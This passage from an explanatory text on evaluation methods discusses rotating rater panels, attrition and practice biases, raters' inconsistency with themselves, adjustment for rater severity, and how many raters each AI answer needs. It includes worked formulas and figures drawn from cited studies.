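As long as the whole panel rates both the anchors and the new answers, the split doesn't change the correction for a new model, which is to subtract 0.2 points. If only the stayers rated the anchors, the evaluator would see a fall of 0.2 points and add 0.2 instead, an error of 0.4. However, the split does show that choosing joiners who resemble the leavers would help more here than retraining the stayers.

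### Rotating panels

A rotating panel replaces some of its members on a schedule, so that consecutive rounds overlap. The US Current Population Survey, which produces the official unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for four more. Three-quarters of the sample therefore carries over from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next.

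A values panel of 100 could recruit 25 people a year for four-year terms. The overlap makes changes easier to detect, because much of the difference between people cancels out when the same people rate twice:

standard error of the change = σ × √(2 × (1 − overlap × r) / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of members' average scores, r is the correlation between a member's averages in the two years, and n is the size of the panel. With σ = 1 point and r = 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 points if no members stay, 0.10 if three-quarters stay and 0.08 if everyone stays.

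Attrition can bias such a panel because people who leave early may differ from those who serve the full term. Practice can also bias it, because people may rate differently as they gain experience. In the Current Population Survey, households have tended to report more unemployment in their first interview than in later ones.

Rotation lets an evaluator measure the effects of both attrition and practice. Suppose second-year members give the anchors an average rating of 6.0, while that year's newcomers give them 6.3. The second-year group began with 25 people, who averaged 6.3 in their first year. The 20 who stayed had averaged 6.2 that year, and the five who left had averaged 6.7. Attrition therefore explains 0.1 points of the 0.3-point gap, and practice probably explains the other 0.2, as long as the two groups of recruits were alike to begin with.

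If the mix of new and experienced members stays the same, these biases stay roughly constant and mostly cancel out of comparisons between years. This is difficult to achieve at the start, because a panel that recruits 100 people at once has only newcomers in year 1 and 75 experienced members in year 2. If experience lowers scores by 0.2 points, the mean falls by 0.15 points even if nobody's values change. Giving the first recruits terms of one, two, three and four years produces an even mix from year 4 onwards, so results from earlier rounds need more caution.

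If raters serve four-year terms, nobody from year 1 is still rating in year 5. Comparisons over longer periods then depend on either anchors or a chain of raters whose terms overlap, and errors accumulate along that chain.

### The same person and the same reply

Even when a pool keeps the same members, their scores can change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. One person rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the score depended on whether the person saw the reply as balanced or evasive. Another participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

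Those examples come from 44 identical repeats that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how often people contradict themselves. To estimate how often this happens, Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, where one person had scored both exchanges in each pair. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs, about 20%.

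That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 59 on average, yet the 44 identical repeats differed by only 35. The median participant's own rate was 56%, so the true share may be well above 20%.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If attrition reduced the less consistent raters from 50% to 30% of a panel, the average harm rating would rise by 0.2 × 13.2 = 2.6 points even if nobody changed their mind. Some of this difference may be an artefact of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent. Personal characteristics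 predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so an evaluator couldn't screen for it at recruitment.

Hidden repeats give a cleaner measure because the evaluator chooses them before seeing any scores. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator gave the same label to 76% of the 80 hidden repeats and the other to 84%. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", not into or out of "annoying".

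The two annotators disagreed with each other much more than with themselves about which passages were annoying. Only 29% of the passages that annoyed one of them also annoyed the other. Their ratings also moved apart over time. One annotator found 11.5% of 2026 uses annoying in the earlier set of passages and 17.9% in a later set, while the other's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The two sets contained different passages, and the second annotator's change could be due to chance. The average of the two shares rose by only about 1.5 points, so the average alone would have hidden most of the change.

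Ghafouri and colleagues note that in more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Where researchers have collected repeat ratings, the gaps between them are short, at about three weeks for the research ideas at Duke and two to eight weeks for the bilingual hate-speech labels. None of these studies had the same people re-rate the same value-laden AI answers over several years, so they can't show how much a values panel drifts per year.

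### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings OpenAI collected for its research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

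The model estimated each rater's severity and how much of the scale the rater used. Most raters were close to average, but three were consistently lenient and three were fairly severe. One of the severe raters also stuck to the middle of the scale.

T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of any AI model. After the adjustment for rater harshness, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback scored higher than all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores were misleading because some models had harsher raters than others.

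That explanation may be wrong. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each source's ratings because they couldn't estimate one for all 19 together. Separate fits can have different zero points, so a difference between two adjusted averages may partly reflect where each scale starts. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and the ranking is weaker evidence than the finding that the raters differed.

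When a panel's members change, adjusting for rater severity also requires some of the same people or answers to appear in more than one round. Each new rater could provide this overlap by rating 50 stored answers before starting. The adjustment would still treat a new rater's low scores for evasive answers as severity, even if the rater had thought carefully about evasion and objected to it.

### How many raters each answer needs

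Korn and Welty of Google simulated evaluations using real ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness. They found that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. If 30% of people find an answer offensive, there is a 17% chance that none of five raters will object to it. With ten raters, the chance falls to 3%.

Studies differ on whether to use more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 could be worthwhile on a fixed budget, but in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Korn and Welty's results suggest that the answer depends on the goal, with more items helping to match the majority's verdict and more raters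 per item helping to capture the range of opinion.

For a panel's average score, the number of different people matters as well:

error variance = σ²(answers) / answers + σ²(raters) / people + σ²(noise) / ratings

If all three standard deviations are 1 point, 1,000 ratings can give very different precision.

| Answers | Ratings per answer | Different people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.11 |
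| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.32 |

If the same people rate two models, their general severity cancels out of the difference between the models' scores, but if a new group rates the later model, each group's severity affects that difference.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how many ratings it took to tell a simulated model that matched human raters from one with 30% of its responses scrambled. They used social media comments that different groups had labelled in batches of 20. On several measures, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 once they accounted for the separate groups. They tried only certain totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Two successive releases of a chatbot probably differ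 by less than these simulated models did, so telling them apart would take even more ratings.

Pandita and colleagues point out that many evaluations don't keep a persistent identifier for each rater. Without one, an evaluator can't allow for these differences between groups or tell which of last year's raters are still on the panel.
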